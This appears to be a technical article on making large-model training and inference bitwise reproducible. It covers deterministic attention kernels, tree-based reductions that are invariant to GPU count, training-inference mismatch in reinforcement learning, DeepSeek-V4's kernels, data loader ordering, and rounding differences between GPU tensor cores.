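DASH sped up a whole transformer block (one layer of the model, including its forward and backward passes) by 2 to 10% in language models. The tests ran models such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on one text of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 tokens at a time. The average gain, including some image models, was about 5%, which Qiang and colleagues say matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs. All gains are relative to a deterministic baseline, so ordinary atomic additions may still be faster. If the largest speedup applied to the case with the largest loss, throughput would rise from 62% of the nondeterministic level to about 79%.

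### FoldAttention: add integers instead

Making the order of additions irrelevant also avoids the waiting. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) converts each contribution to an integer before adding it. Integer addition is exact as long as the total doesn't overflow, so processors can use atomic additions in any order and still get the same bits.

As a decimal example, suppose the contributions to a gradient are 0.3337, −0.1214 and 0.0579, and the kernel rounds to thousandths. The integers are 334, −121 and 58. They add up to 271 in every order, so the gradient is 0.271. The exact sum is 0.2702. Rounding loses some accuracy, but it happens before the addition, so the order of addition can't affect it.

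All processors must use the same rounding step, and they need to know it before they start adding. Let B be an upper bound on the sum of the contributions' absolute values. FoldAttention multiplies each contribution g by

α = 2^(30 − ⌈log₂ B⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. It then rounds to the nearest integer, adds, and divides the total by α. The choice of 30 ensures that the total fits in a 32-bit integer. With C contributions, the error is at most C·B/2³⁰. For 128 contributions, that is about a ten-millionth of B.

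A short preliminary kernel computes B from the largest values in the inputs. This step is also deterministic, because a maximum does not depend on the order of comparison. B covers the worst case, so gradients much smaller than B lose relative precision. But on data from real training, the overall error matched FlashAttention-3's to three digits, and the relative errors of individual numbers were similar up to the 99th percentile.

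Achanta compared the backward pass with several others on one H100. On eight shapes taken from real models, with at least 16,000 tokens each, FoldAttention ran:

- 1.29 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode
- 1.23 times as fast as the deterministic mode of its successor, FlashAttention-4
- 1.32 times as fast as DASH
- 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel.

On another set of 24 shapes, the deterministic kernel was about 3% slower than the fastest nondeterministic one. These comparisons also reflect other differences between the kernels. To isolate the effect of determinism, Achanta put ordinary atomic additions for the query gradients into the same kernel. This made it 1.0% faster, so by this measure determinism slows attention's backward pass by about 1%.

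A training step for a full one-billion-parameter Llama model took the same time with deterministic kernels as with nondeterministic ones, to within 0.5%. Three deterministic runs of 2,000 steps, with about 16,000 tokens per step, produced bitwise identical weights. Their loss on held-out text was 3.946, compared with 3.939 to 3.951 for runs with nondeterministic kernels.

These runs were small and used only one GPU, so they exchanged no gradients. The kernels support only Hopper GPUs such as the H100, and Achanta leaves a version for the newer Blackwell chips to future work. The kernels also do not yet handle latent attention, the memory-saving design that DeepSeek's models made popular.

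### The cost of a whole training step

A slower backward pass in attention lengthens only part of the step. If it normally takes a share s of the step and its throughput falls by a fraction l, the whole step becomes longer by

s × (1/(1 − l) − 1).

With a share of 20% and a loss of 37.9%, this is 0.2 × 0.61, or about 12%. The table applies the same calculation to other shares and kernels, always relative to the same step with atomic additions.

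| Deterministic method | Backward pass takes 10% of step | 20% of step | 40% of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3, largest loss in Qiang and colleagues' tests | 6.1% | 12.2% | 24.4% |
| The same case with DASH's largest speedup | 2.6% | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| FlashAttention-3, Achanta's tests (24% longer) | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| FlashAttention-4, Achanta's tests (19% longer) | 1.9% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
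| FoldAttention (1% longer) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Attention makes up a larger share of the work on long texts, because its computation grows with the square of text length while most other computation grows in proportion to length. Determinism therefore adds more overhead when training on long texts.

NVIDIA's October 2026 post "Scale Bitwise-Deterministic Pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core" describes deterministic training in Megatron Core, the company's library for training large models on many GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues put the method's overhead at 2% over nondeterministic execution, in 8-bit and 4-bit formats and with the backward pass included. In their comparison, it guarantees the same bits only when a run repeats with the same configuration, and not after a change in the batch size, the division among GPUs or the chip. They do not give the model, text length or number of GPUs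 behind the 2%, but the figure is plausible because FlashAttention-4's deterministic mode would add about that much overhead if attention's backward pass took a tenth of the step.

Determinism slows other setups much more. Rhyner and colleagues timed their own 4-bit method on AMD's MI350X against both ordinary and deterministic BF16 training. At the larger input sizes, it took 0.81 to 1.00 times as long as ordinary training and 0.59 to 0.89 times as long as deterministic training. Where the second ratio was 0.59, deterministic training must have taken at least 0.81/0.59, or about 1.37, times as long as ordinary training. At smaller sizes with tensor parallelism, the two ranges were almost the same (1.05 to 1.36 against ordinary training and 1.03 to 1.34 against deterministic training), so determinism probably slowed training little there. The deterministic runs used PyTorch's deterministic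 mode, which affects other operations as well as attention.

### Settings in common use

A fixed seed does not control the order of addition, so developers have to combine it with settings in several layers of software:

| Software | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | Replaces nondeterministic operations where it can, and otherwise stops with an error |
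| TorchTitan, PyTorch's training library | `deterministic` | Does the same for a training job and disables some optimized kernels |
| cuBLAS | `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | Fixes the library's working memory, which can otherwise affect results when several operations run at once |
| Megatron | `--deterministic-mode` | Forces deterministic kernels and rules out some merged ones, such as the merged loss calculation |
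| Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library of model kernels | `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` | Disables nondeterministic kernels, including those for attention |
| NCCL | `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` | Disables the automatic choice between ways of exchanging data |
| rocBLAS, AMD's matrix library | `ROCBLAS_DEFAULT_ATOMICS_MODE=0` | Disables atomic additions in matrix multiplication |
| PyTorch's compiler | `TORCH_COMPILE_DISABLE=1` | Disables the compiler, which merges operations into faster kernels |
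| Primus | `PRIMUS_TURBO_AUTO_TUNE=0` | Disables autotuning of Primus's own fast kernels |

In Primus, setting `PRIMUS_DETERMINISTIC=1` applies the last five of these and also turns off tuning in hipBLASLt, another AMD matrix library. It does not turn on Megatron's or TorchTitan's own deterministic mode, so the developer has to do that separately. If Megatron's mode is on but one of the required AMD settings is missing, Primus will not start the job.

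For NVIDIA hardware, vLLM's documentation for vime, a reinforcement learning program, recommends uninstalling FlashAttention-3 and then combining Megatron's deterministic mode with the settings for NCCL, Transformer Engine and cuBLAS. Uninstalling FlashAttention-3 gives up all of its speed, including the part that its own deterministic mode would have kept.

AMD advises developers to use deterministic mode for debugging and validation and to switch it off for production runs, but Qiang and colleagues describe deterministic training as an increasingly standard practice in industry. The two views may reflect different software. AMD's mode runs without the compiler, autotuning, atomic additions or the faster ways of exchanging data. AMD gives no figure for the combined slowdown, but someone who only has to replace the attention kernel will lose much less speed.

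General settings may also not cover kernels written for one model. For example, the deterministic switches do not affect Primus's own Triton kernels for DeepSeek-V4. AMD tested an eight-layer version of the model on its MI355X GPUs and found two sources of variation in the backward pass: a kernel for hyper-connections, which are the model's extra links between layers, and a group of fast attention kernels that use atomic additions.

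The configuration that did repeat exactly turns off more than a dozen kernel options and uses a basic form of attention that stores a score for every pair of tokens. With 64 heads and one text of 16,384 tokens, those scores would take 34 GB per layer in a 16-bit format. AMD therefore recommends this configuration only for checking correctness with short texts. An automated test compares the list of kernel options with the source code and fails if someone adds a new merged kernel without classifying it.

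AMD's test compared the losses printed by two runs. Printed losses can fail to show small differences, as the training logs did at first in Chang and colleagues' runs. Comparing a state hash, a short fingerprint of all the weights and optimizer values, would reveal these differences immediately.

### Finding bugs and faulty chips

A software bug or a faulty chip can damage a large training run, and the effects may not be visible until much later. Developers often look for the cause by comparing the run's loss or gradient size with another run's. Both measures are noisy, and an error in one of millions of operations barely changes them.

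*OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool that compares two runs operation by operation. It fingerprints the numbers that pass between operations and matches the fingerprints across the two runs, even if the runs scheduled their work differently. It then finds the longest stretch from the start in which everything is bitwise identical, and the first mismatch after that shows developers where to look.

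Comparing training runs to find errors only works if correct runs produce identical results. With atomic additions in attention, the first mismatch would usually be a harmless rounding difference in the first backward pass. Zhou and colleagues therefore control the harmless sources of variation before comparing the runs.

ByteDance has used OpGuard in pre-training and later stages of training to diagnose more than twenty production problems, shortening debugging from days to minutes. The causes included races in kernels, where the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first, and silent data corruption, where a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error.

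In an ordinary run, a small silent fault looks like a rounding difference. In a deterministic run, a developer can repeat a suspicious step from its saved inputs and compare the bits. Another GPU of the same model is best for this, because a permanently damaged chip may make the same mistake twice. Repeating every step would double the computation. Repeating one step in a hundred would add about 1%, but would miss a brief fault in any of the other 99.

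*TrainSDC* (2026) tests a cheaper approach, which is to repeat a step only when a check inside it raises an alarm. The replay happens before the weights change, so a fault that the checks catch does no lasting harm. One of the checks recomputes part of the path that produces attention's queries and keys. The researchers corrupted between 10 and 100,000 values at a time in the forward passes of two small models and counted how often the checks called for a replay:

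| Corrupted values | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The checks raised only one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, but they missed more than half of the smallest faults. A full replay on a healthy GPU would reveal any fault that changed the step's result. If such a fault is not caught at the time, training continues from the wrong weights, and a later replay on healthy hardware will not match.

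## Keeping the same bits across GPU counts and between training and sampling

A deterministic setup normally gives the same bits only if each run splits the computation across the same number of GPUs, so an auditor with fewer GPUs than the developer can't match the original exactly. Removing this restriction would also help developers with reinforcement learning, where one program generates a model's answers and another trains on them. The two programs often use different GPU layouts, and small rounding differences between them can ruin the training.

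### A tree that fits any number of GPUs

Under tensor parallelism, most matrix multiplications in a typical model compute each sum on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues identify two exceptions in each layer, the last multiplication in attention and the last in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 512, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The exact total is 514.5. Each GPU adds its share from left to right, and then the GPUs combine their partial sums from left to right.

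| GPUs | Partial sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 | 513 |
| 2 | 512 and 1.6 | 514 |
| 4 | 512, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 | 515 |

With more GPUs, more of the small numbers combine before they meet the large one.

A fixed binary tree removes the dependence on the number of GPUs. It always adds neighboring numbers first, then neighboring sums, and finally the two halves. The number of GPUs decides only where each addition happens:

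| Additions | Results | On one GPU | On two GPUs | On four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring numbers | 512, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | All local | Two on each GPU | One on each GPU |
| Neighboring sums | 513, 1.6 | All local | One on each GPU | First exchange between GPUs |
| The two halves | 515 | Local | Exchange between GPUs | Second exchange between GPUs |

This works for any power of two. Write T for the tree sum, and let C GPUs each take an equal, consecutive block of the N numbers. Each GPU's own tree sum is then exactly one branch of the full tree, so

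T(k₁, …, k_N) = T(T(block 1), …, T(block C)).

Zhang and colleagues prove this by induction. It is true for one GPU. If it holds for C/2 GPUs, it also holds for C GPUs, because it holds for each half of the numbers and the last addition joins the halves in the same way in every layout.

Their tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK) apply the idea to matrix multiplication. In BF16, each leaf of the tree is the result for one tile, which covers 256 terms of the sum. If the number of tiles is not a power of two, the kernel first adds a few tiles one after another to make each leaf. For example, a sum of 6,144 terms has 24 tiles, which form eight leaves of three tiles each. The kernel reads the tiles in order, and whenever it has two sums at the same level, it adds them and moves the result up a level, like a carry in binary arithmetic. The researchers wrote their own routine to add results across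 GPUs, because NCCL offers a tree only between machines and still adds in a chain within each machine.

The experiments covered four models with fixed random seeds on every combination of four GPU counts and three batch sizes, except that the largest model was not run on a single GPU. On AIME'24, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different outputs per question across the 12 combinations. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to 7.87, and adding TBIK reduced it to 1. With batch-invariant kernels alone, batch size did not affect the output on one or two GPUs, because two partial sums give the same total in either order, but it could still affect the output on four or eight. One output on each of the two smaller GPU counts and three on each of the two larger ones would make eight, which is close to the measured 7.87.

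In a test of Qwen3-8B on four NVIDIA H20 GPUs with 64 requests per batch, the full method took 22 to 63% longer than ordinary BF16 serving. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this and the trees for another 5 to 30. The tree-based matrix multiplication ran at 63% of cuBLAS's speed, partly because it has to store partial sums until they can be combined. Only two multiplications in each layer need it, which limits its effect on the total time.

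TBIK does not yet support quantized models, and the tests ran without CUDA graphs or reuse of cached prompts. vLLM splits long prompts into chunks when memory runs short, which changed some results even on one GPU. For Qwen3-32B on two L40S GPUs, the researchers had to process one request at a time to avoid this.

### Why rounding matters in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question, a grader gives the answer a reward, and training makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more probable. Most developers generate the answers with a sampling engine such as vLLM and update the weights with a training engine such as Megatron or FSDP. (FSDP is a form of data parallelism in which GPUs split the storage of the weights but not the sums.) Both engines hold the same weights, but they use different kernels, batch shapes and layouts, so they assign slightly different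 probabilities to the same token.

This breaks an assumption behind the training. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, changes the weights θ after a sampled token a by

μ · R(a) · ∇ log π_train(a),

where μ is the step size, R(a) is the reward and π_train(a) is the probability that the training engine computes. The method is on-policy, meaning that it assumes the token came from the same probabilities it is updating. In practice the token came from the sampling engine's probabilities.

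*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the sampling engine continued "The problem states" with "that", but the training engine's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the two engines' log-probabilities differed little on average, but the largest gaps were close to 1, so one engine assigned a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where rounding can change which subnetworks are used.

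Developers can correct for the gap without removing it. Suppose a token has a probability of 20% in the training engine and 25% in the sampling engine. The token appears too often in the samples, so the developer multiplies its effect by 0.20/0.25, or 0.8, a correction called importance sampling. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this ratio corrects only for the choice of the next token, not for the chance that the sampling engine produced the text before it. Correcting for that too means multiplying by the ratios of all earlier tokens, and the product can become extreme. If every ratio in a 10,000-token answer were 1.001, their product would be about 22,000.

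*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* therefore caps the ratios, a method called truncated importance sampling, and reports that this stabilizes training even when the sampling engine uses a quantized model. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists other remedies. One records which subnetworks the sampling engine chose and reuses those choices in training. Another replaces BF16 with FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits instead of BF16's 8.

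### What happens when the gap is zero

The strongest evidence that the mismatch does harm comes from VeXact, a sampling engine from ByteDance whose token probabilities are bitwise identical to FSDP's. It uses the same model code and batch-invariant kernels as the training engine and never splits the sums in attention. The researchers trained models with VeXact and with vLLM, keeping everything else the same.

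In REINFORCE training of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run began to fail after 280 steps. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

They also tested GRPO, a widely used method that makes several updates from each batch of answers and limits the size of each update by comparing a token's new probability with its old one. The old probability can come from either the training engine or the sampling engine, and on Qwen3-1.7B the reward fell with both. When the training engine recomputed the old probability, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. When the sampling engine supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93, and runs with two other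 random seeds gave similar results.

Using the sampling engine's own probabilities does not fully solve the problem, because the gradients still come from the training engine. An update that improves the training engine's probabilities may not improve the sampling engine's. Over the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when using VeXact.

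The researchers also tested a remedy that takes less compute. They capped the correction ratio for each token and discarded whole answers whose total mismatch was too large, and the reward then closely followed VeXact's. Training can therefore stay stable without exact matching, but the thresholds need tuning, and a developer who has no exact run to compare against must set them by trial and error.

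Zhang and colleagues eliminated the mismatch between training and sampling when the two engines use different layouts. They added TBIK to vLLM, which sampled with tensor parallelism across four GPUs, and to FSDP, which trained without tensor parallelism. After training on grade-school math problems, Qwen3-1.7B answered 73% of test questions correctly on the first try, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary kernels. The test had only 64 questions, so the difference between 73% and 60% is about eight answers.

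### From two copies of a model to one

The teams behind vLLM and TorchTitan released an open-source version in November 2025. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how they checked every kernel in the forward pass, imported vLLM's batch-invariant kernels into TorchTitan, and wrote backward passes for them. Over 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B learned faster and reached a higher reward than with mismatched kernels, but the run took 2.4 times as long. vLLM and TorchTitan also had separate copies of the model's code, so a small edit to either copy could bring the mismatch back.

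TorchTitan now uses a single model definition for both engines. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that compiling this shared model, along with other improvements, cut a ten-step run from 446 to 70 seconds. The baseline was uncompiled code, so the speedup does not show that exact matching is now fast. PyTorch still lists compiler optimizations that preserve matching bits as future work.

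*TorchTitan Update* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the current version, TitanRL, gives bitwise identical log-probabilities in the training and sampling engines in supported on-policy configurations. This mainly helps with debugging, because if a new kernel changes the rewards, the developer can rule out a mismatch between the engines as the cause. However, many large runs are not on-policy. They generate answers while training continues, so the sampling engine often has slightly older weights, and matching kernels can't remove that difference.

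*IsoExec*, a post by Jiang (2026), extends the approach to vLLM and Megatron. The developer writes an execution contract, a machine-readable list of every choice that could affect rounding, and each engine checks its kernels and GPU layout against it. The software will not install the kernel if the developers have not shown that the tree gives the same bits at the chosen GPU count. The two engines also compare hashes of their contracts.

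IsoExec uses a fixed tree for tensor parallelism. When the GPUs also divide the tokens among themselves between layers, it keeps the same tree and gives each GPU only its part of the result. When GPUs hold different subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model, it adds the subnetworks' outputs in the order the model selected them, not in the order of the GPUs. It does not yet cover context parallelism.

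Some newer models need more than a fixed order of addition because they use different algorithms for training and generation. A linear-attention layer summarizes earlier tokens in a running state instead of looking back at each one. During generation it updates the state one token at a time, but training software processes the text in chunks, which is faster on a GPU and rounds differently. The TorchTitan team made the two match by processing tokens one at a time in the forward pass of training too. This slowed math workloads by a factor of two to three and one agent workload by a factor of about five.

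IsoExec first computes the state at the start of each chunk, then processes all the chunks in parallel, going token by token within each. During generation, it resets the state to the matching value at each chunk boundary. A layer takes 1.43 times as long in training and 1.38 times as long in generation as it does with the ordinary mixture of algorithms.

Jiang measured the full cost on eight H100s by training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses such layers, for 50 steps:

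| Average time per step | Ordinary engines | IsoExec | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 591.3 s | 776.6 s | 31.3% |
| Training | 498.6 s | 591.3 s | 18.6% |
| Whole step | 1,224.6 s | 1,534.0 s | 25.3% |

The mismatch was zero in the operations that the contract covers, but the reward did not improve noticeably. This does not contradict the VeXact results, because ByteDance's larger model started to fail only after step 280. A short run may therefore gain nothing from the extra 25%.

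Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains models for other businesses, already sells exact matching for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model. Its *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* compares two runs on one reasoning task. With mismatched engines, the correction method discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward still fell from about 0.9 to under 0.2 around step 20. With bitwise identical engines, the method discarded none and the reward stayed high.

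The company also argues that reusing the choice of subnetworks isn't enough for GLM-5.2. The model's attention uses only a selection of earlier tokens, and rounding can change that selection too.

Fireworks AI says determinism barely slows its system. As evidence, it reports that its training engine processes about 3,500 tokens per second per machine, about as many as an open-source implementation. For generation, where IsoExec slowed down most, it compares GLM-5.2 only with the previous version of the model, which does not show how much determinism slows generation. The exact match also applies to a particular setup that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. These are one vendor's results on one task, but they show that customers have a reason other than auditing to pay for determinism.

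### DeepSeek-V4

The best evidence that a frontier-scale developer has adopted determinism throughout its work comes from DeepSeek. The larger of its two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company designed its kernels to produce matching bits in pre-training, later training and serving, so that faults would be easier to find and the model's behavior would stay consistent after pre-training.

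DeepSeek uses two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order. The first processes each text on a single processor unit of the GPU. The second spreads each text over several units, which exchange partial results through fast on-chip memory. DeepSeek runs the first kernel while there are enough texts to fill every unit, and the second for the remainder. For example, if a GPU has 132 units and must process 140 texts of equal length, the first kernel handles 132 texts and the second handles the last 8, which would otherwise leave 124 units idle.

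DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS everywhere with DeepGEMM, its own matrix library, because cuBLAS is not batch invariant. It stopped using split-K in most cases and made other optimizations to recover the lost speed. It still uses split-K for a multiplication in the model's hyper-connections that has only 24 outputs per token, too few for a small batch to keep the GPU busy unless the kernel splits the sums. The kernel stores the partial sums separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order. This makes the result repeatable, but it is batch invariant only if the first kernel splits the sums at the same places for every batch size.

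The backward pass needed two more changes:

- In attention, several processor units add to the gradient of the same key and value. DeepSeek gives each unit its own buffer instead of using atomic additions, then adds the buffers in a fixed order.
- In mixture-of-experts layers, several GPUs send results to the same buffer on another GPU, and their positions used to depend on which arrived first. DeepSeek now works out the order of the tokens in advance and gives each sending GPU a separate area.

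DeepSeek rounds the subnetworks' gradients to BF16 before the GPUs combine them, which halves the traffic. Each GPU then collects the pieces it needs and adds them locally in FP32, instead of passing a running sum from GPU to GPU. DeepSeek chose local addition for accuracy, but it also makes the order of addition easier to control. The rounding is stochastic, meaning a random number decides whether each value is rounded up or down, so an exact replay also needs the random number generator's state.

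DeepSeek writes many of its other kernels in TileLang, a language for GPU kernels. DeepSeek turns off compiler shortcuts that reduce accuracy and matches the TileLang compiler's rules to those of NVIDIA's compiler. Engineers can then check a new kernel bit for bit against a handwritten one, instead of allowing a tolerance that could hide a mistake.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead only in words. It calls the overhead of batch-invariant attention "negligible" and that of the kernels as a whole "minimal", and says that its matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major scenarios. It doesn't report a measured slowdown for a training step or a live server, a baseline for comparison, or how much memory the separate buffers take. The description of the kernels includes no test showing that two training runs, or runs on different numbers of GPUs, ended with identical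 weights.

Still, a company that trains at this scale would be unlikely to accept a large slowdown throughout its work, so the real overhead is probably small. Others can't get deterministic results at such low overhead just by downloading the model. AMD's deterministic configuration for it, for example, is slow.

### Keeping the data in the same order

Changing the number of GPUs can also change which examples the model sees at each step, a much larger difference than rounding causes. Suppose a data set has 16 documents and each step uses eight. With two GPUs, a data loader might assign documents 1 to 8 to the first and 9 to 16 to the second. The first step then uses documents 1 to 4 and 9 to 12. With four GPUs, each gets four consecutive documents, so the first step uses 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14.

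To avoid this, the loader can fix the order of the whole data set, assign examples to each step, and only then divide each step's examples among the GPUs. MosaicML's *Elastic Determinism* describes an earlier loader that supports several GPU counts. A run can start on 24 GPUs, continue on 16 and finish on 48 with the same loss curve, provided the total batch size stays the same.

Zephon, the data loader that PyTorch presented for TorchTitan in October 2026, keeps batches the same when the GPU count changes, while preparing the data during training. It mixes data sets, converts text to tokens, packs short texts together and shuffles them, so users don't need to store a prepared copy. In one test, its developers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, stopped at step 150, and resumed on 8, 32 and 64. Each run followed a different loss curve with a standard loader, but with Zephon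 the curves coincided and a hash of every batch matched the original run.

They then trained the model from scratch on 20 billion tokens with each number of GPUs. The table shows the largest difference in score between GPU counts on two sets of benchmarks, in points:

| Benchmarks | Standard loader | Zephon |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM Core v1 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| FineWeb | 0.64 | 0.011 |

With the standard loader, the differences are about four times the thresholds that the benchmarks' creators used to judge whether one data set was better than another. A developer who tests two data sets on different numbers of GPUs could therefore mistake an effect of the GPU count for an effect of the data.

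Zephon hashes the data but not the weights. Scores still differ slightly between GPU counts, as one would expect if each count groups the gradient sums differently. An auditor who used Zephon to replay a step on fewer GPUs would process the right examples but get results that differ in the last bits.

A fixed tree could in principle solve this too. The developer would divide each batch into, say, 64 equal parts and always add their gradients in the same tree. On 64 GPUs, each would compute one part. On eight, each would compute eight parts in turn and hold up to three partial gradients in memory while computing the next. Ordinary training keeps only one running total. For a one-billion-parameter model in FP32, each partial gradient takes 4 GB if it isn't split across GPUs.

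## Getting the same bits on different chips

A fixed tree of additions gives the same bits on one GPU or on eight if all the GPUs round the same way, but different types of chip often round differently. Some of a model's additions happen inside tensor cores, where software can't change the order or the rounding. Chips also differ in how they compute exponentials and how they treat very small numbers.

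A checker can reproduce the developer's bits on different hardware if the developer uses only operations that every chip performs identically, but this slows the original run. Otherwise, the checker has to emulate the developer's hardware in software, which makes the check extremely slow.

### How tensor cores add

A tensor core multiplies each pair of inputs exactly, then adds several products at once to the running total from its earlier steps. To add them, it lines up the binary digits of all the numbers, including the running total, with those of the largest one, cuts off the digits beyond a fixed number of binary places, and sums the rest. Chips differ in how many products they add at once and how many places they keep.

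Chipmakers don't publish these rules, so researchers work them out from test inputs. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a huge number in one position of a sum, its negative in another, and the same tiny number everywhere else. The chip loses every tiny number that it adds before the huge ones have canceled, and keeps those that it adds later. If there are 16 products and the huge numbers come first, an A100 keeps eight of the tiny numbers, because it adds the products in two groups of eight. An H100 keeps none, because it adds all 16 at once.

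Xie and colleagues covered ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD. They wrote a program that imitates each matrix instruction, and its output matched the hardware's bit for bit on more than a million sets of random inputs per instruction.

For example, suppose a program multiplies the row (4096, 1, 1, 4096) by the column (4096, 0.75, 0.75, −4096) in FP16. The products are 16,777,216, 0.75, 0.75 and −16,777,216, so the exact total is 1.5. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), the A100 keeps 24 binary places and the H100 keeps 25. Since 16,777,216 is 2²⁴, the smallest amount the A100 can represent alongside it is 1, and the smallest for the H100 is 0.5. The A100 therefore truncates each 0.75 to 0, while the H100 truncates each to 0.5.

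Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, found three more rules in three generations of AMD's data center GPUs. Applying all five rules to the same sum gives three different answers:

| GPU | How it adds the four products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | Up to eight at once, cutting each 0.75 to 0 | 0 |
| NVIDIA H100 | Up to 16 at once, cutting each 0.75 to 0.5 | 1 |
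| AMD MI100 | Four at once, exactly, with one rounding at the end | 1.5 |
| AMD MI250 | In pairs, rounding each to FP32 to get 16,777,216 and −16,777,215 | 1 |
| AMD MI300X | Up to eight at once, cutting each 0.75 to 0 | 0 |

A programmer can choose the inputs to each instruction and the order the instructions run in, but can't control what happens inside an instruction. Khattak and colleagues therefore conclude that software control cannot make these units produce the same results.

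A newer chip can be less accurate than an older one. Suppose the first eight products are 0.25 each and the ninth is 16,777,216. The A100 adds the first eight to get 2, then adds the large number and returns the correct sum, 16,777,218. The newer H100 lines up all nine with the large one, loses every 0.25, and returns 16,777,216. Valpey (2025) identified the tensor cores' behavior as truncation, correcting earlier studies that described it as rounding toward zero. Rounding toward zero would mean adding all the numbers exactly and then cutting the total, which here would give the right answer on both chips.

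The MI300X rounds some numbers down instead of toward zero, so reversing the signs of the inputs can change the size of the result. If it adds a product of 16,777,216 to a running total of 1.5, it returns 16,777,216. With both signs reversed, it returns −16,777,218. Xie and colleagues warn that this can bias results under some conditions.

For 16-bit inputs, the A100 and L40S follow the same rule, and the H100, H200 and B200 share another. Cooper and colleagues saw the same grouping when they ran nine matrix products on tensor cores in the reduced-precision TF32 mode, using one fixed kernel setup. The A100 and L40S agreed on all nine, and neither matched the H100 on any. Chips that share a rule can still give different results if the library picks different kernels for them. Cankaya found that the A100 and L40S, running ordinary software, gave different hidden states for the same prompt.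 The grouping also depends on the number format, because the H100's native 8-bit instructions keep only 13 binary places, while the B200's keep 25.

### Exponentials, tiny numbers and random numbers

Arithmetic outside the tensor cores is more uniform. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point numbers defines the exact result of an addition, a multiplication, and a fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c with a single rounding. Differences arise when one compiler fuses the multiplication and addition and another doesn't. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 if the chip fuses the multiplication and subtraction. If it doesn't, the product rounds from 1.0201 to 1.02 and the answer is 0.

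The standard does not fix the results of functions such as exponentials and sines. NVIDIA's GPUs have special circuits that use lookup tables to approximate exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots. Cankaya found that these circuits always give the same result for the same input, but that it can differ from the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last place. Attention computes an exponential for every weight, and RMSNorm divides by a square root, so these approximations affect every layer. Many models also encode token positions with sines and cosines, which are computed by software libraries. NVIDIA's GPU library gives slightly different values from the usual CPU library.

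Chips also differ in how they handle subnormals, the numbers closest to zero, which a format stores with fewer significant digits. With 16-bit inputs, the matrix cores in AMD's MI100 and MI300X keep subnormals, while those in the MI250, from the generation between them, replace subnormals with zero. In FP16 this affects every number smaller in magnitude than about 0.00006, and gradients are often that small. Xie and colleagues confirm that the 16-bit instructions in the MI250's generation have a reduced range, which earlier reports had linked to worse training.

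Donaghy and colleagues note that CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each come with their own random number generator, so the same seed produces a different sequence on each. If a training run uses these numbers for dropout or initial weights, the difference between chips is far larger than a rounding error.

### How often the chip changes the answer

*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) gives an idea of how much these differences matter in practice. It studies AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. For each input and seed, the model generates five candidate structures and ranks them by a score based on its own confidence. The study compared results on two generations of Google's TPU chips, three NVIDIA GPUs and an Intel processor, using the same inputs, weights, seeds and settings.

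The main test used 60 proteins, each with a small molecule bound to it, with five seeds per protein. Moving from one TPU generation to the next changed the first-ranked structure in 18.0% of the 300 predictions. Both TPUs used the same compiler version and precision settings, so the difference came from the chip and the code that the compiler generated for it. Recompiling the model on the same TPU never changed the first-ranked structure. On NVIDIA's L4 GPU, recompiling alone changed it in 7.3% of predictions, possibly because the compiler can choose GPU kernels by timing them.

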